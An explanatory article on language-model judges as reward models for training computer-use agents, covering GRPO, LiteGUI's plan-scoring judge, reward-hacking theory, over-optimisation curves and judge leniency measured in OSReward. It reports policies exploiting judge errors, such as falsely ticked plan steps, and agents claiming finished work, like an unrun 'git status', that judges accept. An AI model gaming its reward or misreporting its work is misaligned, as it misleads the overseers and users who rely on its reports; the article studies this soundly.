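# Language-model judges as reward models in reinforcement learning for agents, and how agents over-optimise them

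## Training agents with rewards, and why a model is used as the grader

A computer-use agent is a program that uses a language model to operate ordinary software. It takes in a screenshot and returns a mouse click, a key press or text to type. Developers usually start by training the model to copy recorded demonstrations. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, some procedure gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

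In some of these systems, part of the score comes from a second language model, the *judge*, which reads the agent's output and grades it. Judges are useful because they can grade work for which nobody has written a test. But they make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including output that doesn't deserve its score. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when training keeps raising the score while the agent's actual work stops improving or gets worse.

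### A folder on the desktop

The model in training, which chooses what to do next, is the *policy*. Suppose it is told to create a folder called Reports, and the screen shows an open file manager. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same example in *LiteGUI* to illustrate their method for training small desktop agents. On their Ubuntu screen, three actions are correct: right-clicking on empty space to open a menu, clicking an icon in the top bar, or pressing Ctrl+Shift+N.

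At each screen, their policy writes some reasoning, then a checklist called the *subtask plan*, then an action. For this task, the plan might read "[x] open the file manager, [ ] create a new folder, [ ] name it Reports", where the cross marks a step that the policy counts as done. The policy carries the plan from one screen to the next, so the plan preserves progress that the latest screenshot may no longer show. A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of screens, reasoning, plans and actions from one attempt.

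When a model learns by copying a demonstration, only one of the three correct actions counts as right. If the person who recorded the demonstration pressed Ctrl+Shift+N, clicking the icon counts as wrong, although the icon would have worked just as well. A reward can credit all three actions, but computing that reward is difficult.

### Why not simply check for the folder?

The obvious reward is 1 if a folder called Reports exists at the end and 0 otherwise. This is a *task reward*, because it comes from a check of the work itself, and a trainer who has such a check should use it. But it carries very little information. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical trajectory lengths of 50 to 200 steps, with a reward of zero at every step but the last. An attempt that gets forty-nine steps right and then misspells the folder's name earns the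 same zero as one that opened the wrong program at the start. The algorithm can't tell from that zero which step caused the failure, a difficulty known as credit assignment. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) raises the same concern about long solutions when training a model on mathematics problems, and tries rewarding each reasoning step as well.

Somebody also has to write the check. A check for a folder takes one line of code, but for "tidy up this spreadsheet" it is unclear what the code would test. Hu and colleagues list the evidence that a hand-written rule can use (a changed web address, the state of a form, a new database entry) and note that this evidence is incomplete when goals are ambiguous or depend on the user's preferences. For reasoning tasks, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that hard-coded checkers mostly need a known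 right answer and that many of them give feedback only at the end.

Testing an end state also requires the trainer to run the agent's actions on a live machine and reset the machine afterwards, many thousands of times. Wu and colleagues avoid this in LiteGUI by showing the policy screens from old recordings and scoring the actions it proposes. Because no action is executed, there is no end state to test, but they can still compare each proposed action with a list of actions that people have verified as correct for that screen. They can't score the policy's plan this way, because a correct checklist has too many possible wordings to list, and whether its ticks are right depends on what the screenshots show. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can at least attempt to compare the checklist with the screenshots. LiteGUI's reward is therefore weighted 0.60 for action matching,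 0.30 for the score from a judge on the trainers' own servers, and 0.10 for format and length.

### Reward models and judges

Models that grade other models come in two main forms, though people use the terms for them loosely. Developers build the older form, a *scalar reward model*, by collecting pairs of answers, having someone mark the better answer in each pair, and training a network to give it a higher score. The usual training loss is −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where R⁺ and R⁻ are the network's scores for the better and worse answers and σ converts their difference into a probability. Only the difference enters the loss, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. The trained network outputs only a score, without an explanation.

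A *prompted generative judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives grading instructions in its prompt and writes a verdict, often with a critique, from which the trainer extracts a grade. LiteGUI uses this kind of judge. It needs no preference data of its own, and a trainer can change what it rewards by editing the prompt. Liu and colleagues report that generative graders often beat scalar ones built from the same base model, especially at picking the best of several finished answers, though they grade more slowly. Scalar models in particular tend to lose accuracy on material unlike their training data. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy's outputs drift away from those the grader was built to assess.

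Liu and colleagues also caution that grading every step does not necessarily solve the credit-assignment problem. Step-level grading often helps when graders select among finished answers, but its advantage is less clear when the grades are used as rewards in reinforcement learning. There, rewards for the whole outcome can do better, and noisy step-level scores can lead to severe *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns the reward without doing the intended task. Their evidence comes from reasoning problems, which usually have a known final answer. A trainer working from recorded screens has no such answer on which to base an outcome reward.

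### From scores to updates: GRPO

However the score arises, an algorithm has to turn it into changes in the policy. The one that matters most here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, and then reinforces outputs that beat the estimate. GRPO drops this second network. It takes one input and lets the policy produce G different outputs for it. Each output i gets a reward rᵢ, and the *advantage* of that output is

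Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update raises the probability of every token in an output with positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an output with negative advantage. Clipping limits how far a single update can reward a change in these probabilities. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 outputs, and LiteGUI uses 16. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that trainers often choose large groups for GRPO because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

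The table shows a group of four plans for the folder task, assuming for simplicity that the judge's grade is the whole reward. Plan D has ticked off "create a new folder", although no folder exists yet. The judge grades sensibly in the left half of the table but misses the false tick in the right half.

| Plan | Reward | Advantage | Reward, tick missed | Advantage, tick missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
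| A: accurate and specific | 0.9 | +1.26 | 0.9 | +0.82 |
| B: accurate but vague | 0.7 | +0.63 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| C: leaves out the naming step | 0.3 | −0.63 | 0.3 | −1.63 |
| D: ticks off a folder that does not exist | 0.1 | −1.26 | 0.9 | +0.82 |

In the first case the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. In the second they are 0.7 and about 0.24. The single wrong grade turns D from the most discouraged plan into one of the two most encouraged. It also removes all of B's reinforcement, even though B and its grade have not changed, because D's undeserved 0.9 raised the mean to B's grade.

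Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 would have produced the same advantages as in the first case, from +1.26 down to −1.26. The advantages depend on the order and relative spacing of the scores within a group, and hardly at all on the size of the differences. A judge's trivial preferences can therefore affect an update as strongly as its serious ones when nothing else separates the outputs. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that uses rᵢ minus the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps small differences small.

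If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that input. This is the biggest problem with end-of-task rewards. LiteGUI's 2-billion-parameter starting model completes about 6% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop tasks. If every task were equally hard, a group of 16 full attempts would contain no success about 37% of the time (0.94 to the power 16). In practice, nearly every group on the hard tasks would contain no success. A judge that gives intermediate grades can break these ties, but only if its grades differ within the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge score that is constant within a group adds no ranking information to the rest of the reward. In addition to the judge's accuracy, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often two outputs in a group receive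 identical rewards and how often the whole group does.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The folder example contains two rankings of the policy's behaviour. One comes from the score that training maximises, the *proxy reward*. The other comes from what the designers want, the *true reward*, which here means that the folder gets made. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise account of when the two can come apart. Write J₁(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average under the first reward function, and J₂(π) for the same under the second. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

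J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, many judges would score a policy that writes beautiful plans but never makes the folder above one that writes clumsy plans but does make it.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner values these at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders, so leaving out the kitchen does no harm of this sort. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, but it rarely is. They prove that when every possible policy is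 allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

That result limits the definition's usefulness, because almost any reward used in practice counts as hackable, even if training would never reach the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly objects that the condition for an unhackable proxy is too restrictive. Its alternative would separate reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the goal, and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. A trainer with an imperfect judge needs to measure how far optimisation can go before the proxy and the true reward diverge.

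### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using scalar reward models that graded chat answers. Tracking the true reward throughout training would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

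The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one (a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved). For reinforcement learning, the curve R = d(α − β log d) fitted well, with α and β estimated from the runs. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, so with a smaller β the policy can move further before more training lowers the gold score. Larger proxy models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, and the gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

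Ordinary noise in the proxy would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the true reward and the error have equal variance, half of each gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. Selecting for a high proxy score would therefore raise the true reward more slowly, but never lower it. Because the true reward did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors were of a more harmful kind. One possibility is that the proxy overrates a recognisable kind of output, which a policy can learn to produce.

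Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Extra data therefore helps little, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by at most about 40%. The formula has no obvious counterpart for a prompted judge, which is not fitted to a set of comparisons.

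Experiments that use a judge as the reward do not always reproduce the early rise and later fall of Gao's curve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does report early gains and late reversals in its gold scores. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), however, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on a judge's verdicts showed no early gain, and its accuracy on mathematics problems, measured on its most likely answer, stayed flat. Training the same way with correct labels as the reward raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the policy could have improved with a better reward. Stopping training at the peak, the natural remedy if Gao's curve holds, would not have helped that run. More recent work, such as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), tries to predict before training starts which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit.

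## How a local multimodal judge scores an agent's subtask plan

The errors a policy can exploit in a judge depend on the judge's inputs and the scoring criteria in its prompt. LiteGUI's judge is Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open-weight multimodal model. Wu and colleagues keep its weights frozen during training and use it to grade only the subtask plan, not the proposed action.

### What the judge reads and returns

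For each plan, the judge receives the user's instruction, the screenshots from the current step and the two before it, the outputs recorded at the earlier steps, and the plan itself. It does not receive the reasoning or the action that the policy generated with the plan, so it cannot detect when the action contradicts the plan, for example when the plan's next step is to open a menu but the action clicks the window's close button.

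The prompt sets four criteria. The plan should be relevant to the task and fit the current state of the screen. It should refer to things shown in the screenshots. It should have the right granularity, usually about three or four subtasks, each concrete enough to carry out directly. Its ticks should match the latest screenshot. Plan D in the folder example fails the last criterion because it ticked off a folder that did not exist.

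The judge gives each plan one of five scores based on all four criteria together. The plans in the right-hand column are invented examples for the folder task, when the file manager is open and no folder exists yet.

| Score | What the prompt reserves it for | A plan that might earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Relevant and grounded, with a precise next step | [x] open the file manager, [ ] right-click empty space and choose New Folder, [ ] type Reports and press Enter |
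| 0.8 | Mostly good, with minor redundancy or awkward wording | The same plan with an extra step, "check that the file manager is open" |
| 0.5 | Partly correct, with a noticeable fault such as coarse steps | [x] open the file manager, [ ] make the folder |
| 0.3 | Weak, underspecified, or blind to a current obstacle | [ ] use the file manager |
| 0.0 | Irrelevant, misleading or unusable | [ ] open the browser, [ ] search for Reports |

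The prompt is inconsistent about how to score a plan whose ticks do not match the last screenshot. One sentence requires a score below 0.5, but the description of 0.5 lists a checkbox mismatch as a fault that fits that score. Plan D could get 0.3 or 0.5 depending on which line the model follows.

The prompt has a special rule for screens where something has gone wrong, such as an error message or an action that the agent keeps repeating without effect. In those cases, the plan's next unticked step has to name a click or input that would fix the problem. The judge must score a plan below 0.5 if it ignores the obstacle, but must not penalise a plan for being short if it consists of a single corrective step. The rule targets a common failure of small agents. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter model trained only to copy demonstrations tried to change the font of a whole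 document. It marked the subtask "Select all text" as done without selecting anything, then clicked the same font menu until it ran out of its 15 steps.

The demonstrations may encourage this rigidity. The prompt used to generate them told the model to keep any subtasks from earlier steps and update only their ticks. It also asked for four to seven subtasks, which is more than the judge's scoring favours. So the judge's rule pushes the policy to revise plans that its earlier training taught it to keep unchanged.

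The judge replies with only a score. It gives no critique and no separate marks for the four criteria, so a trainer who sees a 0.5 can't tell from the reply what was wrong. Wu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0. The judge always takes its most likely answer, so the same plan on the same screen should get the same grade each time. This removes noise from the reward, but it also means the judge will repeat any mistake it makes.

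### Training against the judge

Training uses the judge only after a first stage, called distillation. In this stage, the policy writes an output for each recorded screen, and a larger teacher model computes its own probabilities for each next token in that output. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's. Wu and colleagues also show the teacher a human-verified correct action, choosing the one closest to the policy's attempt.

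Qwen3-VL-32B is both the teacher and, later, the judge. It also generated the demonstrations, checked them by majority vote and proposed the alternative actions that people then verified. By the time GRPO starts, the policy has learned to write plans in the style of the model that will grade them. This probably makes the grades more favourable, and any blind spot the model has will go uncorrected. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and may misjudge plans that use a valid but unusual strategy.

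In the GRPO stage, the judge grades the plan in each of the 16 outputs that the policy writes for a recorded screen. The judge can give only five different scores, so at least four of the 16 plans must get the same one. The action-matching score is finer-grained and can break some of these ties. Because an output's advantage applies to all of its tokens, a good plan also helps reinforce the action in the same output, even if that action is wrong.

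Many GRPO set-ups penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference copy, using a coefficient multiplied by the KL divergence between the two. LiteGUI sets this coefficient to 0, so its objective has no penalty for drifting from the reference. Clipping limits individual updates but not the total distance the policy moves. The main limits on that distance are a very small learning rate (2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 2B model) and a single pass through the data.

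The judge runs on vLLM, open-source software for serving language models that handles many requests at once. Wu and colleagues used two judge servers to train the 2B policy and four to train the larger one, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. The training set holds about 70,000 recorded screens with their histories. If each screen is used once, with 16 outputs per screen, the judge must grade about 1.1 million outputs and process up to three screenshots for each.

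### What the score is not

LiteGUI never executes the proposed actions during training, so the judge receives neither the screens that would follow the plan nor the task's outcome. Its score reflects only whether the plan looks sensible at that moment. Wu and colleagues call the score a "local surrogate" for plan quality and say it neither estimates long-term return nor verifies that the agent recovered from an error.

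This matters most for the rule about stuck states. A plan that reads "[ ] close the error window and click Save again" can earn full marks even if the window has no working close button. Training rewards the policy for writing a plausible correction, but only a live run can show whether the correction works.

The histories also differ between training and live use. In training, each recorded screen comes with earlier outputs from the dataset, including some in which annotators marked mistakes. On a live desktop, the policy reads its own earlier plans, so a false tick at step 3 becomes part of its input at step 4. The reward never measured how the policy handles its own errors.

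Wu and colleagues examined one complete OSWorld run of the 30B model. The agent updated its checkboxes in 357 of 360 logged sessions, but it scored zero on 281 tasks. Of those, 99 ended in a loop of repeated actions and another 42 ended because the agent declared itself finished too early. The rule about loops did not eliminate them, and we can't tell how much the rule reduced them without the same breakdown for a model trained without the judge.

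### Did the plan score help?

Wu and colleagues ran an ablation on the 2B model, switching the plan score and multi-solution matching on and off during GRPO to find out what each contributes. Multi-solution matching credits an action if it matches any of the verified actions for that screen, while single-solution matching credits only one. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right element in a single screenshot, and Lite-Bench is Wu and colleagues' own set of 160 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop.

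| 2B model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.16 | 6.04 | 32.35 |
| After distillation | 42.50 | 11.56 | 55.88 |
| Then GRPO: single-solution, no plan score | 42.37 | 6.56 | 52.94 |
| Then GRPO: single-solution, plan score | 42.50 | 8.13 | 59.20 |
| Then GRPO: multi-solution, no plan score | 42.69 | 11.84 | 60.58 |
| Then GRPO: multi-solution, plan score | 43.13 | 13.24 | 63.13 |

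Adding the plan score to multi-solution matching raised success by 1.40 percentage points on OSWorld and 2.55 on Lite-Bench. It hardly changed ScreenSpot-Pro results, as expected, since that benchmark has no steps to plan. On OSWorld, multi-solution GRPO without the judge improved on the distilled model by only 0.28 points, so most of GRPO's gain there came with the plan score.

The single-solution rows show the risk of relying on the judge to repair a poor task reward. Crediting only one action per screen cut OSWorld success from 11.56% to 6.56%, almost back to the original model's level. The plan score recovered 1.57 points of that loss, while switching to multi-solution matching recovered 5.28.

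These gains are small. OSWorld has about 360 tasks, so 1.40 points is roughly five tasks, and 2.55 points on Lite-Bench is about four. Wu and colleagues give no spread across the five runs for these rows, but they report a 95% interval of 18.1% to 26.5% for the detailed run of the 30B model. Averaging five runs and comparing models on the same tasks should give a tighter estimate, but a difference of five tasks still calls for caution. The ablation also has no row in which the judge grades plans without seeing the screenshots, so some of the gain might come from tidier plans rather than from the judge's ability to check them against the screen.

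The two benchmarks also measure success differently. OSWorld runs scripts that check the result, such as a saved file or a changed setting. On Lite-Bench, GPT-5.4 judges each attempt from its log and screenshots. It agreed with human graders 93.9% of the time, which leaves about ten disputed verdicts in 160 tasks. Many of those errors may affect both agents equally and cancel out. But an agent trained to satisfy one judge model might also have learned to look successful to another. That would not affect OSWorld's scripts, so the smaller OSWorld gain is better evidence that the plan score helped the agent do its work.

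### Three other ways to build the judge

*HI-AGENT* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a phone agent into two models. One writes the next instruction, such as "click Chrome", and the other turns it into a tap at particular coordinates. A frozen Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores the instruction 1 if it meets four conditions and 0 otherwise. The instruction must describe a single action, follow from the current screen and mention an element that is present, and the keyboard must be visible if the action is typing. "Open Chrome and search" scores 0 because it contains two actions.

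These conditions are more concrete than LiteGUI's criteria, and a person could check them quickly. But they mostly test whether an instruction can be carried out, and hardly test whether it is useful. In one edge case given in the prompt, the task is to search for hotels, the results are already on the screen, and the instruction is to click the back button. The prescribed reward is 1 because the action is valid, even though it has nothing to do with the task. A policy could collect this reward indefinitely by making harmless, pointless moves. A separate reward for matching the recorded action discourages this.

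Hi-Agent reached 87.9% on the general tasks of Android-in-the-Wild, a phone-control benchmark, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier reinforcement-learning method. No experiment removed the judge, so its share of the improvement is unknown. Hi-Agent was also trained with a KL coefficient of 0.04, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point than LiteGUI's coefficient of 0.

*Grading with access to the answer.* *Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a coordinator agent. The coordinator receives a question that may involve text, images, audio and video, and at each step it either delegates subtasks to other agents or gives a final answer. The judge is Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed through Anthropic's service. In one call it returns four scores: whether the output format is valid, whether the action is valid, whether the choice of tools is reasonable, and how good the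 decision is overall. The first two scores are 0 or 1, and ordinary code could compute them. The other two run from 0 to 3 before rescaling.

This judge receives much more information than LiteGUI's. Its prompt includes the correct answer to the question and an expert's decision at the same point in a successful attempt. The prompt allows for other sensible approaches, so a coordinator that divides the work differently can still score 2 or 3. A correct final answer always gets 3 for decision quality, and a wrong one gets 0 if the expert would still have been delegating. The score therefore depends on correctness whenever the coordinator answers, and the judge can compare delegation decisions with the expert's.

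In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, this method raised an 8-billion-parameter coordinator's score from 26.3% to 30.0% on OmniGAIA, a benchmark of such mixed-media questions. Copying expert decisions reached 28.6%, and ordinary GRPO reached 27.7%. The results support grading individual decisions, but they do not show how much of the gain came from the four-part rubric and how much came from showing the judge the answer.

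LiteGUI suggests that references could help its own judge. On 50 test screens, Wu and colleagues compared the teacher's scores for actions with and without a reference (a verified correct action) in its prompt. With the reference, the teacher scored a valid action above an invalid one in 77% of comparisons, up from 46% without it. Part of that gain is trivial, because one of the valid actions scored was the reference. But the average score for a different valid action, which was not in the prompt, also rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The judge is the same model as the teacher but gets no such reference. It is untested whether one would improve its grading of plans, as opposed to actions.

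*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each movement. A locally served Qwen3-VL (8B or 32B) judges from the whole generated video whether the robot succeeded. It judges each video five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the attempt earns a reward only if at least four of the five verdicts are "success". Some randomness is needed because all five verdicts would be the same at temperature 0.

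If each of the five votes independently has probability p of being "success", the chance of at least four success votes is 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. This is about 3% for a failed attempt that the judge mistakes for a success 30% of the time, and about 92% for one it mistakes for a success 90% of the time. Voting therefore filters out occasional errors but does almost nothing about consistent ones, which a policy can learn to exploit.

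Wang and colleagues add a second check to catch errors in the imagined video. When the judge accepts an attempt, they generate the video again from the same movements with fresh random noise. If the judge rejects the new version, they drop the attempt from the update. On four sets of simulated tasks absent from the world model's training data, average success was 43.4% before reinforcement learning, 49.4% after training with the voting judge, and 52.3% with the replay check as well. Training with a reward from a small classifier, itself trained on ten demonstrations per set, lowered average success to 31.7%.

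They also found that a minimal prompt worked better than longer ones with detailed robot-specific criteria, which made the judge too strict, so it rejected real successes. This may not apply to LiteGUI's long prompt, since judging whether a cup ended up in a pot is simpler than grading a plan.

### Why run the judge locally?

The most obvious reason to run the judge locally is the number of calls. At an illustrative price of one US cent per grade, LiteGUI's 1.1 million grades would cost about $11,000 for one pass through the data, and researchers usually need many passes to compare settings. A local judge uses computing time instead. Wu and colleagues put their entire pipeline, including data generation, at about 1,200 GPU-hours. Running locally isn't necessarily cheaper, because the judge needs GPUs that could otherwise train the policy, but the cost doesn't rise with every request.

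A local judge also stays the same, whereas the company behind a hosted model can update or withdraw it. An update halfway through training would change the reward even if the trainer changed nothing. With the weights on disk, a trainer can repeat a run against the same judge a year later or re-grade old outputs to investigate a suspicious rise in scores. They can also test the judge on thousands of deliberately bad plans before training begins. Qwen3-VL's Apache 2.0 licence allows these uses.

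A local judge is usually weaker, since a model that fits on a few of the trainer's own GPUs will generally be less capable than the best hosted ones. Hosted judges are not always strong either, and Zhang and colleagues chose Claude Haiku 4.5 because it was lightweight. In LiteGUI, Wu and colleagues used a local model, Qwen3-VL-32B, for the million or so training grades and GPT-5.4 for the much smaller number of benchmark attempts. The local judge matched human grades on 90% of a calibration set, but it is not much more capable than the policies it trains. It completes 85.88% of the tasks in Lite-Bench, and the 30B policy trained on its grades completes 88.75%.

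## How often judges of agent behaviour are wrong, and in which direction

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues compared the verdicts of LiteGUI's judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, with those of human annotators on a held-out calibration set. The two agreed on 90.0% of cases. The judge's precision, the share of accepted work the annotators rated good, was 81.18%. Its recall, the share of good work it accepted, was 94.52%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.7916.

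The figures come without the underlying counts, but a set of 200 cases reproduces all four of them:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate it good | 69 | 4 | 73 |
| People rate it bad | 16 | 111 | 127 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 200 |

Agreement is 180/200 = 0.9, precision is 69/85 and recall is 69/73. Two graders with acceptance rates of 36.5% and 42.5% would agree by chance on 0.365 × 0.425 + 0.635 × 0.575 = 52.025% of cases, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.52025) / (1 − 0.52025) = 0.7916.

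This table is a reconstruction, and the real set could be twice as large, with every count doubled. The error rates would stay the same, because agreement, precision and recall together determine them. The judge accepts 16 of 127 bad cases, a false-positive rate of 12.6%, and rejects 4 of 73 good ones, a false-negative rate of 5.5%.

With 200 cases, a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two true rates were equal. Wu and colleagues say only that the lower precision suggests "an optimistic bias", and these numbers support little more than that. Precision also depends on the mix of good and bad work in the set, and the same judge would reach 88% if there were equal numbers of each.

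A table with two classes reproduces the kappa, so the comparison probably used two labels, good and bad, rather than the judge's five possible scores. If so, the 90% does not measure whether the judge can tell a 0.8 plan from a 1.0 plan, although GRPO will reinforce one over the other.

### Why accepting bad work is the costlier error

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that false positives are more worrying than false negatives, because failing a good attempt leads to a retry or a discarded sample, while passing a bad one hides regressions and can lead developers to select a worse policy.

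Training widens this difference. If the judge rejects a good plan, the policy writes fewer plans like it, so the judge has fewer chances to repeat the mistake. The policy can often succeed another way, for example by using the keyboard shortcut instead of the menu. But if the judge accepts a bad plan, the policy writes more like it, and the mistake becomes more frequent.

When a policy is weak, failures make up a larger share of the attempts a judge rewards, because most of the policy's attempts fail. Suppose a judge with LiteGUI's error rates graded whole attempts by a policy that succeeds 6% of the time, as LiteGUI's 2B starting model does on OSWorld. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept about 57 of the 60 successes and 118 of the 940 failures. Two-thirds of the rewarded attempts would be failures, even though about 88% of the judge's verdicts would be correct.

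False negatives still do damage, since GRPO lowers the probability of any output that scores below its group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, cites a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained on those grades would get the least credit for solving the problems it most needed to learn. The review concludes that the kind of error matters more than the rate, because random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

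### Twenty-seven judges on the same attempts

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) provides much stronger evidence about the direction of error. It tested 27 multimodal models as judges of finished attempts. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models had attempted tasks on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators labelled each run independently and were unanimous on 75% of them. Senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest, which left 1,019 runs, of which 440 were successes and 579 were failures.

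Each judge received the task, the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and answered "success" or "failure". The table shows selected results as percentages. The hard subset contains 284 runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge (July 2026) | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy, hard subset | Failures accepted, hard subset |
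|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 69.7 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 67.3 | 32.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.9 | 20.8 | 4.5 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 7.8 | 27.0 | 63.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 31.0 | 3.2 | 39.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 | 40.1 | 0.2 | 36.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0 | 45.1 | 0.9 | 31.4 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 53.7 | 0.2 | 31.1 | 98.5 |

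On the hard subset, no judge reached 70% accuracy, and the mean was 52%. About 70% of these runs are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have matched the best score. Claude Opus 4.8 was more discerning than such a judge, since it recognised about 70% of both the successes and the failures. Sun and colleagues chose these runs for their difficulty, so the scores don't estimate everyday accuracy. Windows runs were the hardest to judge and mobile runs the easiest.

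Judges usually err towards leniency, though some are strict. Across all 27 judges, accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by three to one, a tendency called *leniency bias*. Even among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run that had stopped short of its goal. Sun and colleagues write that this was the most common error for every judge, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. Their own results show that this cannot be true of GPT-5.2, whose rates imply about 119 rejected successes and 45 accepted failures.

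The three Qwen3-VL models were the most lenient. The 30B version caught only 3 of the 198 failures in the hard subset. Size didn't help, as the 8B model accepted fewer failures than the 235B one. The test did not include LiteGUI's judge, the 32B version, whose false-positive rate of 12.6% is surprisingly low compared with 40% to 54% for the other three. This may be because a plan for one screen is easier to grade than a finished run of dozens of steps, or because the calibration set was easy. Nobody has tested the 32B model on both kinds of work, so I expect its false-positive rate on hard tasks to be well above 12.6%.

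Sun and colleagues also had the judges rate successful runs separately on whether the agent stayed within the task and whether it wasted steps. A judge that always gave the same rating would score 50. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 63.5, far below its accuracy at telling success from failure. LiteGUI's five-level plan score requires this finer kind of distinction.

The leniency also appears outside OSReward's data. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's scripts, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge accepted and the script failed. The scripts contain mistakes too, so some of those runs may have been real successes. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on runs longer than 16 steps, because five final screenshots can't confirm everything a long task required. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 survey, reports that learned judges of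 rob 	runs also tend to accept failures in studies that record the direction of error. It also reports that GPT-5.1 switched between a failing and a passing score on 15.3% of 613 recorded robot runs when the instruction was merely reworded.

### The agent's account and the screen

In one failed run in OSReward, the agent was supposed to run "git status". Neither the command nor its output ever appeared on the screen, but the agent wrote as if it had finished, and judges believed it. In another failed run, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero, which the visible data contradicted.

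To find out what drives such verdicts, Sun and colleagues changed the judges' input one part at a time. Showing three final screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and varying the number from one to sixteen produced no trend. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas asking the same judge again at a temperature of 0.7 changes 6% to 9%. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so a judge can pass a failed run when the agent confidently claims success.

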